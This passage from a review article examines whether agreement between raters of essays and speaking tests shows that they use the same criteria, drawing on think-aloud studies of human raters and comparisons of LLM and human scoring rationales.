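Some of these verdicts are compatible because the schemes apply to different coefficients. The neurologists' diagnoses had a QWK of 0.63 but a plain kappa of only 0.30, so a cut-off for QWK should arguably be higher than one for kappa. But researchers often apply the same labels to both. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood-flow recordings, interprets its kappas on both Landis and Koch's scale and McHugh's, which at least shows readers that the label depends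 on the scale.

Even for a single coefficient, a fixed cut-off can be too strict for one data set and too lenient for another. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) examined two public collections of essays that each had two human scores. The average human–human QWK was 0.754 in ASAP, a collection of student essays, and 0.501 in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Uto then estimated that a model with as much error as one human rater would have a QWK with the average of the two human scores of 0.805 in ASAP and 0.577 in ELLIPSE. A model with a QWK of 0.65 would therefore do worse than a single human on ASAP and better on ELLIPSE, but it would fall below the 0.70 cut-off on both.

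Liu, Brew and colleagues tested c-rater, a program that checks short answers for particular concepts, on four science questions. They called the choice of threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary" and preferred the Landis and Koch labels to the 0.70 rule, partly because their questions were for low-stakes use. The program's agreement with human scores was "moderate to good" by these labels, but they concluded that the program, as currently designed, could not replace human raters.

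### The labels applied to language models

Studies of LLM raters use these standards too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. They recorded QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 for 38 studies and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91 for another 22. They did not calculate an average, because the studies used different coefficients and some reported only their best result. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so these values are weak evidence about current models.

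Li and colleagues use Altman's labels to interpret QWK and later compare the values with the 0.70 benchmark. A QWK of 0.65 would be "good" by the labels but too low by the benchmark. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether agreement is high enough to support essay scoring by LLMs. The spread of results supports this caution better than either standard does. In one of the studies, QWK ranged from 0.03 ("poor") to 0.59 ("moderate") depending on the model, prompting strategy and data set. Li and colleagues also point out that low agreement may be due to inconsistent human scores.

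Agreement standards can also determine which data researchers use. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to extract information from 10,724 research articles, including whether the researchers had shared their code and data. They checked the results against human annotations and kept only the features that met "established inter-rater agreement standards". This is a sensible way to filter out careless extraction, but it depends on a good definition of sharing. Many transportation papers use a public dataset without releasing the processed data behind their own results. If the annotators and the LLM had both counted this as sharing data, they would have agreed and been wrong. Ji and colleagues addressed this problem by setting out their definitions before measuring anything.

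### From reliability to validity

In the earlier example, Rater A judged argument and Rater B judged language, yet they had "almost perfect" agreement by Landis and Koch's labels (κ = 0.84). Raters A and C both judged argument but had only "moderate" agreement (κ = 0.60).

Textbooks usually describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Qualitative Research*, a chapter on marketing research, explains why it is not sufficient: two coders can agree perfectly on a scheme that measures the wrong construct. The claim that it is necessary comes from classical test theory, which Uto also uses. In this theory, each score X is the sum of a true score T and random error:

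X = T + error

Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the errors are independent and the raters are equally reliable, the correlation between two raters' scores is ρ, and the correlation between one rater's scores and T is √ρ. The scores' correlation with any other quality cannot exceed √ρ if the errors are unrelated to that quality. If ρ is 0.65, that limit is √0.65 ≈ 0.81.

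But agreement sets no minimum on validity. Suppose 65% of the variance in essay scores is true-score variance, with 20% coming from argument quality and 45% from grammar, and the two qualities are unrelated. The scores then correlate with argument quality at only √0.20 = 0.45. If the whole 65% came from argument quality, the correlation would be 0.81, and if it all came from grammar, the correlation would be 0. The two raters would agree equally well in all three cases.

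The ceiling also fails if raters use different criteria. In the second batch of essays in the earlier example, argument and language were unrelated, and the κ and the correlation between Raters A and B were both 0. The classical calculation would put the ceiling on validity at 0, but Rater A identified every strong argument correctly. Classical theory treats differences between raters as random error, but these raters differed because each applied a different criterion perfectly. The rule that reliability limits validity depends on the assumption that the differences are random, which cannot be tested from the coefficient.

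### Validity as an argument

Modern validity theory starts from what people want to conclude from scores. Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) takes this approach and describes two main threats: construct underrepresentation, where scores leave out part of what they are meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary because of something else. If a college wants to know whether students can sustain an argument, a grader who ignores the argument and marks the grammar creates both problems.

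Casabianca and colleagues apply these ideas to automated scoring and write that the correlation between machine scores and human true scores determines how large either problem can be. This is reasonable if the average human score represents the construct well. But if human raters reward grammar too much, a model that predicts their average perfectly will do the same. Uto's analysis has a similar limitation because it defines the true score as the expected score over a population of raters, and, as Uto notes, biases that raters share do not average out.

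Kane, in *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992), and later work, recommends setting out each inference between a performance and a decision and then checking the doubtful ones. For the college, the argument might have four steps:

1. The score reflects the qualities in the rubric.
2. Other raters and other essay tasks would give a similar score.
3. Students with higher scores argue better in their coursework.
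4. The college should therefore admit students with higher scores.

Agreement between raters mainly supports the second step, and only the part of it that concerns raters. The first step requires raters to apply the intended criteria, and matching scores are weak evidence that they did. If the first step fails, stronger evidence for the second cannot make up for it.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer, whose work is the source of the 0.70 rule, ask for agreement and also for evidence that the scoring system suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate to independent measures and generalise across tasks and test forms, and that their consequences are acceptable for the whole population and for subgroups. Studies that cite 0.70 as proof that an automated scorer works therefore rely on only one of these requirements. Foltz (2012) also recommends checking both how well a scoring model matches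 human scores and how well its scores fit the construct.

The child care study shows how agreement between raters can differ from agreement with an independent measure. The researchers calculated inter-rater kappas, and also validity kappas that compared the centres' self-assessment answers with direct observation or with documents such as written policies. The middle half of the validity kappas fell between 0.08 and 0.34. The highest was 0.79, for the question about a written policy on physical activity, while a question about how often staff checked whether children were still hungry before serving more food had a kappa just below 0. A written policy is easier to verify than a habit, so some of the low values may reflect how hard it is to observe a habit in a short visit.

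### Can there be validity without reliability?

In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), Moss argues that there can be, if reliability means consistency among independent observations that are supposed to be interchangeable. She contrasts this approach with one from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, in which readers who know the context consider all of a person's work together, challenge one another's interpretations and defend a conclusion with evidence. Academic hiring committees often work this way. Their members may disagree at first, and discussing why can lead to a better decision than averaging their separate scores.

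Li and colleagues used a method of this kind in their review. Five coders coded the 65 studies, the first author recoded them all, and the team settled differences by discussion. They did not calculate an agreement coefficient. Their final data may well be more accurate than any one coder's, but readers cannot tell how often the coders disagreed at first or whether the first author's view usually prevailed.

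Moss's argument shows that low agreement between independent raters need not mean their judgments are worthless, since they may have noticed different things that both matter. But consistency is still important. If a second committee with the same files and the same knowledge would have hired someone else, the losing candidate has grounds for complaint. The argument is also weaker for large-scale testing, where one or two strangers read each essay and never discuss it.

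### What a minimum can do

The best argument for cut-offs is that they discourage careless work. If researchers could decide after seeing their results how much agreement was enough, they could accept almost any coding. A common minimum makes it harder to publish conclusions based on raters who guessed or had unclear instructions. Krippendorff argues in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. AgreeStat's handbook on agreement coefficients says that researchers with long experience of kappa have found Landis and Koch's scale useful.

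Classical test theory supports this defence when disagreements are random. With a reliability of 0.30, a single rater's scores cannot correlate above 0.55 with the quality of interest, so a researcher has good reason to retrain the raters or rewrite the rubric. This supports rejecting some data, but it does not show that the remaining data are sound or that the threshold should be 0.61, 0.667 or 0.70. The argument also works only if researchers choose their threshold in advance, since a result of 0.65 can otherwise pass or fail depending on whom they cite.

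Reidsma and Carletta tested whether a reliability of 0.8 guarantees good data. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels in five categories, then changed some labels to imitate human coding errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the altered and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network did better against the correct labels than the altered ones, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn.

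When the simulated coders instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its score when it was tested against the coders' labels. At low agreement, this made the network look more accurate than it was. The same could happen with κ above 0.8 if the features gave only weak clues to the correct label. An essay-scoring model trained on human scores could similarly reach a high QWK by learning the raters' habitual errors along with their good judgments.

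Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements. One of their suggestions is to test whether two coders' labels are related on only the items where they differ. The test may detect, for example, that one coder regularly labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions. But it cannot detect graders who give an essay the same score for different reasons, because that essay is not among the disagreements.

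## What human graders attend to when their scores agree

Most researchers study why two graders gave an essay the same score by collecting think-aloud protocols, which are transcripts of graders saying what they are thinking while they score. Graders may not mention everything that influences them. Before this method became common, researchers looked for differences in taste by comparing the grades themselves.

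### Schools of thought among readers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see how opinions differed. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about 10% of the variance in another's.

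The researchers then used factor analysis to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together across the papers. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest came from a core of agreement about general merit and from five "schools of thought", which *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavor. Readers from the same profession did not form a natural group. In each field, readers agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

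This is good evidence that educated readers value different things in writing when nobody tells them what to value. It is weaker evidence about graders who agree, because factor analysis can separate two readers only if their grades differ. It would put readers with different criteria in the same school if they usually reached the same verdict, as Raters A and B did in their first batch, so there may have been more than five schools among the 53 readers.

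An earlier study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), had found much less. They analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays and found considerable general agreement and three weak groups of readers, which they thought might be due to chance. Their caution was reasonable because, with 38 essays, the correlation between two unrelated sets of grades has a standard error of about 0.16, so some readers will seem to think alike by luck. With 300 papers, the standard error is about 0.06.

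Diederich later turned the factors into a scoring scale with eight weighted criteria. Critics, including Haswell in earlier work, have blamed the 1961 study for reducing the judgment of writing to a short checklist. After reading Diederich's unpublished papers, Haswell now argues that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences. Most raters in later studies had a rubric that gave them such a vocabulary, and many were trained to use it.

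### Equal scores on different grounds

The most direct evidence about matching scores comes from Orr (2002), *The FCE Speaking test*, which analysed what examiners said while they rated performances in the Cambridge First Certificate in English. The examiners attended to different parts of the assessment criteria and considered many things the criteria did not cover. Some gave different scores, but even those who gave the same score perceived the performance quite differently. Orr concludes that under normal conditions nobody could say how a particular speaking score was reached, which casts doubt on what test users infer from it.

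Raters can also differ in this way when their overall agreement is high. In *Investigating Rating Processes in an EAP Writing Test*, Wu and Ma recorded four raters thinking aloud as they scored 12 essays from an advanced English test in Taiwan. The rubric had four criteria: relevance and adequacy, coherence and organisation, vocabulary, and grammar. Inter-rater reliability was high and the raters stayed close to these criteria, but each tended to concentrate on particular ones. Their first impression of an essay also strongly influenced them, and they used shortcuts, such as looking for topic sentences to judge organisation, although the rubric did not mention topic sentences.

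Four raters and 12 essays are a small sample, but the result is to be expected when raters weight the same criteria differently. Suppose one rater gives content three times as much weight as language, and another does the reverse. If content and language correlate at 0.8 across the essays and neither rater makes errors, their scores will correlate at 0.95. Even if content and language are unrelated, the scores will correlate at 0.60, because each rater gives some weight to both. Differences in emphasis are therefore harder to detect from scores than the difference between Raters A and B, who had no criterion in common. They also matter less for most students, though they can matter a great deal for a student with excellent ideas and poor grammar.

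*Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (Lumley, 2002) shows in more detail how raters depart from a rubric while appearing to follow it. The Australian government used the test to help decide which asylum seekers and other temporary residents could stay. Lumley chose four experienced raters of proven reliability from the 65 who were accredited. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

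Of the 3,747 comments that the raters made while scoring, 89% concerned features named in the rubric. A researcher who stopped there would probably conclude that the four applied the same criteria. Lumley looked at how they used the criteria and found large differences. One task told candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition. Two candidates explained instead why they deserved to win it, and the raters responded as follows on the criterion called "task fulfilment and appropriacy":

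- Rater 1 considered both texts irrelevant and gave each a 1, although she called the first "completely comprehensible" and thought the score for the second rather harsh.
- Rater 2 also objected to the relevance of both, but gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, apparently because the second was longer.
- Rater 3 had no objection to the relevance of either text and worried about whether the meaning was clear.
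- Rater 4 penalised only the second text for irrelevance.

In this example the raters differed in both their scores and their reasons, but the rubric's wording would also allow raters to give the same score for different reasons. A text earned a 1 if it was entirely inappropriate to the context *or* mostly incomprehensible. Two raters could both give a 1, one because the candidate had missed the point and the other because the English was unreadable, and both would be applying the rubric correctly.

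Rater 3 had a different problem with a short text about something made of oak. She said it matched the description for a 4 for task fulfilment but was "not full enough" in ideas. The rubric did not mention length or the number of ideas, so she looked for other places to take marks off. She considered a lower score for cohesion, remarked that the grammar was "actually quite good" while giving it a 3, and finally lowered the score for presentation because of "a couple of spelling errors". Lumley calls this a feeble pretext. Her comment would count as a comment about spelling, which the rubric covers, although her real objection seems to have been that the text was too short.

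Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression of a text and then use the rubric to justify a score. His evidence supports this for difficult texts, but perhaps not for ordinary ones. He chose scripts that had received surprising scores because he expected them to bring out the problems raters have. Raters may well match simpler texts to the rubric as its designers intended.

A similar study suggests that raters differ most over difficult passages. In *Investigating Raters' Use of Analytic Descriptors in Assessing Writing*, Wu examined how four raters at the National University of Singapore marked undergraduate essays for content, language and organisation. The raters followed broadly similar steps but handled difficulties very differently, especially when judging content.

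The same rater can also apply different criteria to different essays. Sahan and Razi (2020), in *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?*, recorded 28 raters at Turkish universities as they scored 16 essays by learners of English. The raters emphasised style, grammar and mechanics in weak essays, but rhetoric and their general impression in strong ones. Essay quality affected their behaviour more than their experience did. If raters share this tendency, they have more in common than a list of each rater's favourite criteria would suggest. But agreement about weak essays is then poor evidence of how raters judge strong ones, since raters who agree about bad grammar may still disagree about what makes a good argument.

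### Do raters who agree more work differently?

Wolfe compared how raters with high, middle and low agreement think aloud, to test whether agreement is related to how raters reach their scores. His model of essay scoring separates the rater's procedure from the qualities the rater considers. The raters came from a project in which 60 people scored about 6,500 narrative essays by tenth-grade students in a week, using a six-point scale. After two days, Wolfe calculated an intraclass correlation for each rater, comparing the rater's scores with those of randomly selected second raters on the same essays. He then randomly chose 12 raters from each third of the distribution. The average intraclass correlation was 0.87 in the highest group, 0.80 in the middle group and 0.74 in the lowest.

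These 36 raters then scored another 24 essays while thinking aloud. Two people experienced in scoring essays and training raters divided the transcripts into separate thoughts and classified them. They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.93. The table gives the averages for each group.

| | Highest agreement (0.87) | Middle (0.80) | Lowest (0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early decisions per rater | 0.42 | 8.33 | 6.33 |
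| Evaluations made while still reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Evaluations made after reading but before scoring | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| Evaluations using the rubric's wording | 47% | 34% | 34% |
| Evaluations citing a specific feature of the essay | 17% | 18% | 27% |
| Criteria mentioned per essay | 3.63 | 3.48 | 3.59 |
| Evaluations about storytelling | 44% | 41% | 50% |
| Evaluations about organisation | 23% | 32% | 20% |
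| Evaluations about style | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Evaluations about mechanics | 12% | 8% | 13% |

The averages are a safer guide than the effect sizes in Wolfe's article, which do not follow from its t values.

The 12 raters in the highest group announced a score before reading the whole essay about five times in total, compared with about 100 times in the middle group and 76 in the lowest. They usually read to the end, reviewed what they had noticed and then chose a score, while the other raters more often stopped to evaluate an essay as they read. Raters in the highest group also used the rubric's vocabulary more often.

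Agreement carried some information about how these raters worked, since one group of 12 raters made five early decisions and another made 100. Perhaps raters who wait until the end consider the whole essay, while those who decide early rely on whichever part they have read. Wolfe compares waiting to the way experts in other fields think about a whole problem before trying to solve it.

However, the differences do not change steadily with agreement. The highest group stands out, but the middle group made more early decisions than the lowest, and both used the rubric's wording equally often. Even the lowest group's average of 0.74 was above the 0.70 cut-off for automated essay scoring, although that cut-off applies to QWK. A programme that accepted any rater above 0.70 could have accepted raters from all three groups, even though the groups read quite differently.

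The groups differed much less in what they looked for. They mentioned about the same number of criteria per essay and switched between criteria at about the same rate. Wolfe reports that the lowest group emphasised storytelling more and that the highest group was more likely to consider the qualities equally. But the highest group still commented on storytelling nearly four times as often as on mechanics. The middle group, whose agreement was between that of the other two, stood out for its attention to organisation. A reader could not use these figures to infer from a rater's intraclass correlation which quality mattered most to that rater.

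Raters within a group also varied. In the highest group, the standard deviation for the share of comments about storytelling was nine percentage points, as large as the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. The share of evaluations made after reading averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so a rater could easily be at 40% or 75% and still belong to the group with the best agreement. The groups also overlapped. If the shares of rubric wording were roughly normally distributed, there would be about a 20% chance that a randomly chosen rater from the lowest group used the rubric's wording more than a randomly chosen rater from the highest group.

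Raters who use the word "organisation" because it is in the rubric may still mean different things by it, and Wolfe did not study how raters defined the criteria. A rater can also use the rubric's vocabulary for a judgment made on other grounds, as Lumley's Rater 3 did when she cited spelling but was bothered by length. The difference between the vocabulary figures, 47% and 34%, is therefore better evidence that the highest group had learned the rubric than that its members understood it in the same way.

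Davis (2014) found a similar contrast between procedure and criteria in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*. He asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL iBT, a test of academic English, and divided them into three groups by the consistency and accuracy of their scores. The more proficient raters replayed scored examples more often and took longer to decide. But the groups did not obviously differ in how often they mentioned various features of language, and individual raters varied considerably.

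Davis also found a small but significant correlation between the score a rater gave one speaker and the score that rater had given the previous speaker. This suggests that raters partly judge each performance by comparison with the last, which is not part of any rubric. If two raters hear the recordings in the same order, this could slightly raise their agreement without reflecting anything about the speaker.

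### Three approaches to one rubric

Experienced raters can use the same rubric in different ways even when they have taught it to others. DeRemer (1998), in *Writing Assessment*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, studied three eighth-grade English teachers who trained colleagues throughout Vermont to use the state's writing rubric. They scored 24 texts on purpose, organisation, details, voice and tone, and grammar. Each score was one of four words from "Rarely" to "Extensively", and there were 360 scores in all. DeRemer mapped the sequence of thoughts behind every score and found three approaches:

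- **Search:** the rater compares the text with the wording for two or more possible scores until one seems to fit.
- **Simple recognition:** the rater assigns a score at once from a general impression.
- **Complex recognition:** the rater analyses the relevant quality in the text and then assigns a score without considering alternatives.

The raters used simple recognition for 161 of the 360 scores. In these cases they gave their reasons after the score and changed their minds only three times. Their explanations may still have been accurate, because an experienced teacher can recognise poor organisation before putting it into words. But someone who read only the explanations might wrongly think the raters had carefully compared the writing with the rubric.

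For example, two teachers scored a student's letter of introduction for details. Pat, who had taught the student, looked at how many details there were and immediately chose "Frequently", citing "lots of details" such as why he liked to draw and what he liked to eat. Kathy, who did not know him, looked at whether the details belonged together. They seemed random to her, so she hesitated between "Rarely" and "Sometimes". She settled on "Sometimes" and wondered whether randomness was his style.

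DeRemer's raters did not agree closely. They gave identical scores 37% to 43% of the time, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. Most of her detailed comparisons, including this one, concern texts that received different scores, so the thesis cannot show that raters with high agreement often take different approaches.

DeRemer reports that Tom and Kathy, who were both scoring Pat's students, took the same approach on a proportion of judgments ranging from 0.08 to 0.10. A range for a single pair suggests a separate figure for each of the three approaches. If so, they took the same approach on at most 30% of judgments, which is no more than if each had chosen an approach at random. If they also gave the same score at least 37% of the time, as the overall figures suggest, some of their matching scores must have come from different approaches.

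But raters who take different approaches may still apply the same criterion. One rater may see at a glance that an essay has no clear order, while another reaches the same conclusion after comparing two descriptions in the rubric. DeRemer argues that a score based on a general impression means something different from one based on an analysis of the text. This is convincing when the general impression brings in other qualities, as it may have done when Pat drew on what she knew about her students, but less convincing when both raters can point to the same weakness in the essay.

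### Does training align reasoning or only scores?

Testing programmes train raters partly to remove such differences. The best evidence that training can change what raters attend to comes from Davis, who observed the same 20 teachers before and after training. In the first session, the teachers could listen to scored examples but had no rubric. Training then introduced the rubric, explained the scores of some examples and gave the teachers practice. They then completed three more sessions over about three weeks. In every session, they scored 100 recordings and thought aloud about 20 more.

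After training, the teachers agreed more with one another and with established reference scores. Raters at all three proficiency levels also talked more about how speakers developed a topic, probably because the trainers had given specific instructions about it. Every teacher received the training, so practice might explain some of the improvement in scores, but it would not so easily explain why the teachers began to pay more attention to topic development, which the training had covered in detail.

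According to Lumley, Weigle found in 1994 that training made essay raters more reliable because they came to share a better understanding of the rubric's terms and levels. Lumley's own figure of 89% also suggests that trained raters at least discuss the qualities listed in the rubric.

Davis found that experienced teachers' severity and internal consistency met the usual standard for operational language tests in the first session, before they had seen the rubric. The scored examples seem to have been enough to show them how to use the scale. Examples show what kind of performance receives a 3 but don't explain why, so two raters can draw different conclusions from the same recordings. Davis suggests that a rubric may describe only some of the criteria that raters use.

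The way raters practise may also teach them more about scores than about reasons. After each practice rating, Davis's teachers saw the reference score. This would correct a teacher who gave a 2 when the reference score was 3, but not one who gave a 3 for the wrong reason. The explained examples could help more with reasons, since they connected scores with features of the performance. Because the teachers received both the reference scores and the explained examples, the study cannot separate the effect of learning the reasons from that of learning the scores.

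Lumley's raters show that training can fail even when it covers the exact point in dispute. The trainers had discussed irrelevant answers at length and wanted raters to tolerate them. When Rater 2 reached the second text about deserving a house, she checked her notes. According to her notes, a text was acceptable as long as it had something to do with the topic. She decided that this one did, but not enough, and marked it down. Rater 1 had received the same guidance and gave the text a 1. Both remembered the training but disagreed about what it required in this case, and more detailed guidance might only have led them to disagree about another phrase.

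Lumley argues that training mainly teaches raters to express and justify their decisions in terms the institution accepts, although he also thinks it creates some common understanding. Wolfe's results fit both effects. All his raters had trained on the same rubric, and those with the highest agreement used its wording most often, yet 53% of their evaluations were in their own words. This does not prove they were using other criteria, since a rater can describe a quality in the rubric without quoting it.

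Experience after training does not seem to remove the remaining differences. In Davis's study, further sessions had little effect on scoring patterns, although agreement with the reference scores continued to improve somewhat. He cites earlier studies, including Weigle's, in which essay raters who gained experience became more consistent with themselves but not necessarily with others. Sahan and Razi, however, suggest that practice may make raters' decisions less variable. Their least experienced raters changed their behaviour more between weak and strong essays than the other groups did. But the study compared different people at one point in time, so the experienced raters may have been steadier from the start.

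Training thus appears to affect reasoning most clearly when it gives raters a specific quality to look for, as it did with topic development. There is much weaker evidence that it teaches raters to weigh several qualities in the same way. Researchers could test this directly by training one group with explained scores and another with scores alone, then giving both groups essays on which the intended criterion conflicts with an irrelevant one. If both groups agreed equally well on ordinary essays but only the first followed the intended criterion on the conflicting ones, the explanations would have changed raters' reasoning in a way that could not be seen from agreement on ordinary essays.

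## When a language model gives the human's score for other reasons

Reasons for scores are much easier to collect from LLM raters than from human raters. To learn why a teacher gave an essay a 4, a researcher has to record the teacher thinking aloud or ask for a written justification, while an LLM can easily generate a rationale for every score. That rationale may not be what produced the score, but researchers can still compare it with the reasons human raters give for the same work.

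### Story retells from Ghana

Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts (2025), in *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines*, compared human and model scores and reasons on a reading test. Ninety-five adolescents in Ghana read a 400-word story and retold it. Three people with teaching experience scored each retell as bad, mediocre or good. One teacher wrote a justification for 94 of the scores, and the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to score each retell and explain the score. The researchers judged by hand whether the model and the teacher had made the same point. For example, they counted "lacks essential narrative elements" and "missing key story components" as similar.

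The published percentages are enough to work out the number of retells of each kind:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, similar explanation | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Same score, different explanation | 32 | 30 | 27 |
| Different score, similar explanation | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Different score, different explanation | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of matching scores with a different explanation | 44% | 43% | 40% |

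Between 40% and 44% of the matching scores came with a different explanation from the human's. Matching scores were only weakly associated with similar explanations. Of Claude's 72 matching scores, 40 had a similar explanation, compared with about 35 expected if scores and explanations were unrelated.

Gemini's scores matched the teacher's more often when their explanations differed (77%) than when they were similar (70%), but with so few retells, this gap could easily be due to chance. In 18 cases, Gemini's explanation was similar to the teacher's but its score was different. Gemini scored more generously than any other rater in another part of the study, so it may have identified the same weaknesses as the teacher but penalised them less.

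Henkel and colleagues suggest that an explanation from Claude or GPT-4.1 that resembles a teacher's could be a sign that the model's score is trustworthy. This has limited practical use, because a school can compare the two explanations only after a teacher has scored the retell and explained the score.

The low quality of the retells probably made it easy for raters to agree for different reasons. Earlier in the study, 64 of 88 retells had the lowest of the three scores. A rater who gave every retell that score would have matched the human's score 73% of the time, about as often as the three models did, though with a QWK of 0. A bad retell usually has several faults, so two raters can give it the same low score when one notices missing characters and the other a muddled order of events.

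The models also agreed with the humans more often when the case was clear. The three human raters gave identical scores to 62 of the 94 retells, and the majority score of the three models matched theirs on 82.3% of these (QWK = 0.808). On the other 32, the models' majority matched the human majority 50% of the time (QWK = 0.516). This is better than chance, although Henkel and colleagues call it chance level. Three evenly used scores would produce only 33% agreement by chance, and a QWK of 0.516 is well above 0. Henkel and colleagues also conclude that the models' explanations are unreliable for ambiguous retells, but their figures don't establish this because they don't report separately how often explanations differed on clear and ambiguous retells.

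The study's main weakness is that it has no explanations from a second human. In Orr's study, speaking examiners who gave a performance the same score still perceived it quite differently, so two teachers might also have given different reasons for 40% of their matching scores. The figures show that the models often gave different reasons from this teacher's, but not that they differed from her more than a colleague would have.

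### High agreement and dissimilar rationales

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used an automatic measure of how similar the models' rationales were to the raters'. Thirty US college students learning Chinese answered an email about climate change, and two certified raters scored the answers from 0 to 6. One rater then gave seven LLMs scored examples and had them score the same answers with rationales. The researchers turned each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculated the cosine similarity between the model's embedding and the rater's. A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

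| | QWK with the human | Similarity when scores matched (essays) | Similarity when scores were one point apart (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 (19) | 0.457 (11) |
| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.433 (16) | 0.479 (14) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 (18) | 0.622 (10) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.451 (14) | 0.581 (1) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 (15) | 0.610 (11) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.460 (14) | 0.544 (12) |
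| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 (12) | 0.421 (12) |

GPT-4o's scores agreed with the human's (QWK = 0.874) almost as closely as the second human's did. Yet its rationales were much less similar to the human's than those of o1, which had a QWK of only 0.657. Across the seven models, QWK had a rank correlation of −0.11 with the similarity of rationales for matching scores, so choosing a model by its QWK would have revealed almost nothing about whether its reasons resembled the rater's.

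Hua and colleagues' results do not show that rationales were more alike when scores matched, although their discussion says similarity was consistently higher in those cases. Their averages show the reverse for every model except Gemini 1.5. Across all models, average similarity was 0.49 for matching scores and 0.52 for scores one point apart. The Gemini 2.0 comparison should be ignored because it relies on a single essay and the published counts cover only 15 of the model's 30 essays. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. Similarity was lower when scores were two points apart, but there were only 14 such cases, spread over four models.

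The similarity measure may partly explain this result. Embeddings can place "the grammar is strong" close to "the grammar is weak", because both are about grammar. Hua and colleagues also deleted all non-English characters before the comparison, which would have removed any Chinese words that a rater quoted as evidence. A similarity of 0.45 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the human's rationale for one essay is to the model's rationale for another, since all the rationales apply the same rubric to answers to the same email. The study used 30 essays, one person's rationales and models that are now old. The researchers present it as a demonstration of a method, not as a result that generalises.

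### Comparing reasons one at a time

A more precise method is to split each rationale into separate reasons and count how many the two raters share. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of chatbot answers in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Human experts had chosen the better answer in each pair and explained why. GPT-5 divided each explanation into distinct reasons, and the researchers kept the pairs whose explanations contained three to seven. Each LLM under test then chose an answer and listed five reasons. Another LLM compared the two lists, matching each of the model's reasons to at most one of the expert's. Wang and colleagues call the average share of the expert's reasons that the model also gave "rationale consistency".

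The best of the 19 models reached about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the experts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one pair of answers, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert and both models chose answer B. The expert gave four reasons, including that answer A never named the product and that it exceeded the limit. The o3 model identified both of these and recovered three of the four reasons overall. The o3-mini model recovered none. It credited B with keeping to the limit because B was labeled "Under 100 Characters", and it did not count the characters in either answer.

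A score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the models' reasons were wrong. The measure gives no credit for good reasons that the expert left out, and a model that gives five reasons cannot match all of a list of seven. A second expert would not list exactly the same reasons either. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the scores themselves, because both models were scored against the same lists.

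In medicine, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared an LLM rater with clinicians who judged whether a chatbot's answers were complete. When both considered an answer complete, their reasons fully matched in 49.4% of cases and had nothing in common in 49.3%. This mismatch may matter less than it seems, since raters who are satisfied with an answer have no particular fault to agree on. But the reasons also differed for an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, which both raters scored low (60% from the model and 50% from the clinician). The clinician marked it down for not warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model marked it down for not explaining when to stop exercising or which conditions, such as preeclampsia, make weightlifting too risky.

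By contrast, *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support conversations, concludes that when humans and LLMs agree on the better of two replies, they often respond to similar qualities. Human judges chose a reply and explained their choice in their own words, without seeing the rubric that the LLM raters used. The researchers coded the human and LLM explanations with a shared list of themes, such as whether a reply names the person's feeling or offers a practical next step, and adjusted for the length and position of the replies.

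These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the amount of shared reasoning depends on how finely researchers divide the reasons. The clinician and the model would have given the same reason for marking down the pregnancy answer under a theme called "missing safety advice", but they shared no reasons when each piece of advice had its own entry. A claim that two raters reason alike is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing the researchers' categories.

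### The same reason with a different score

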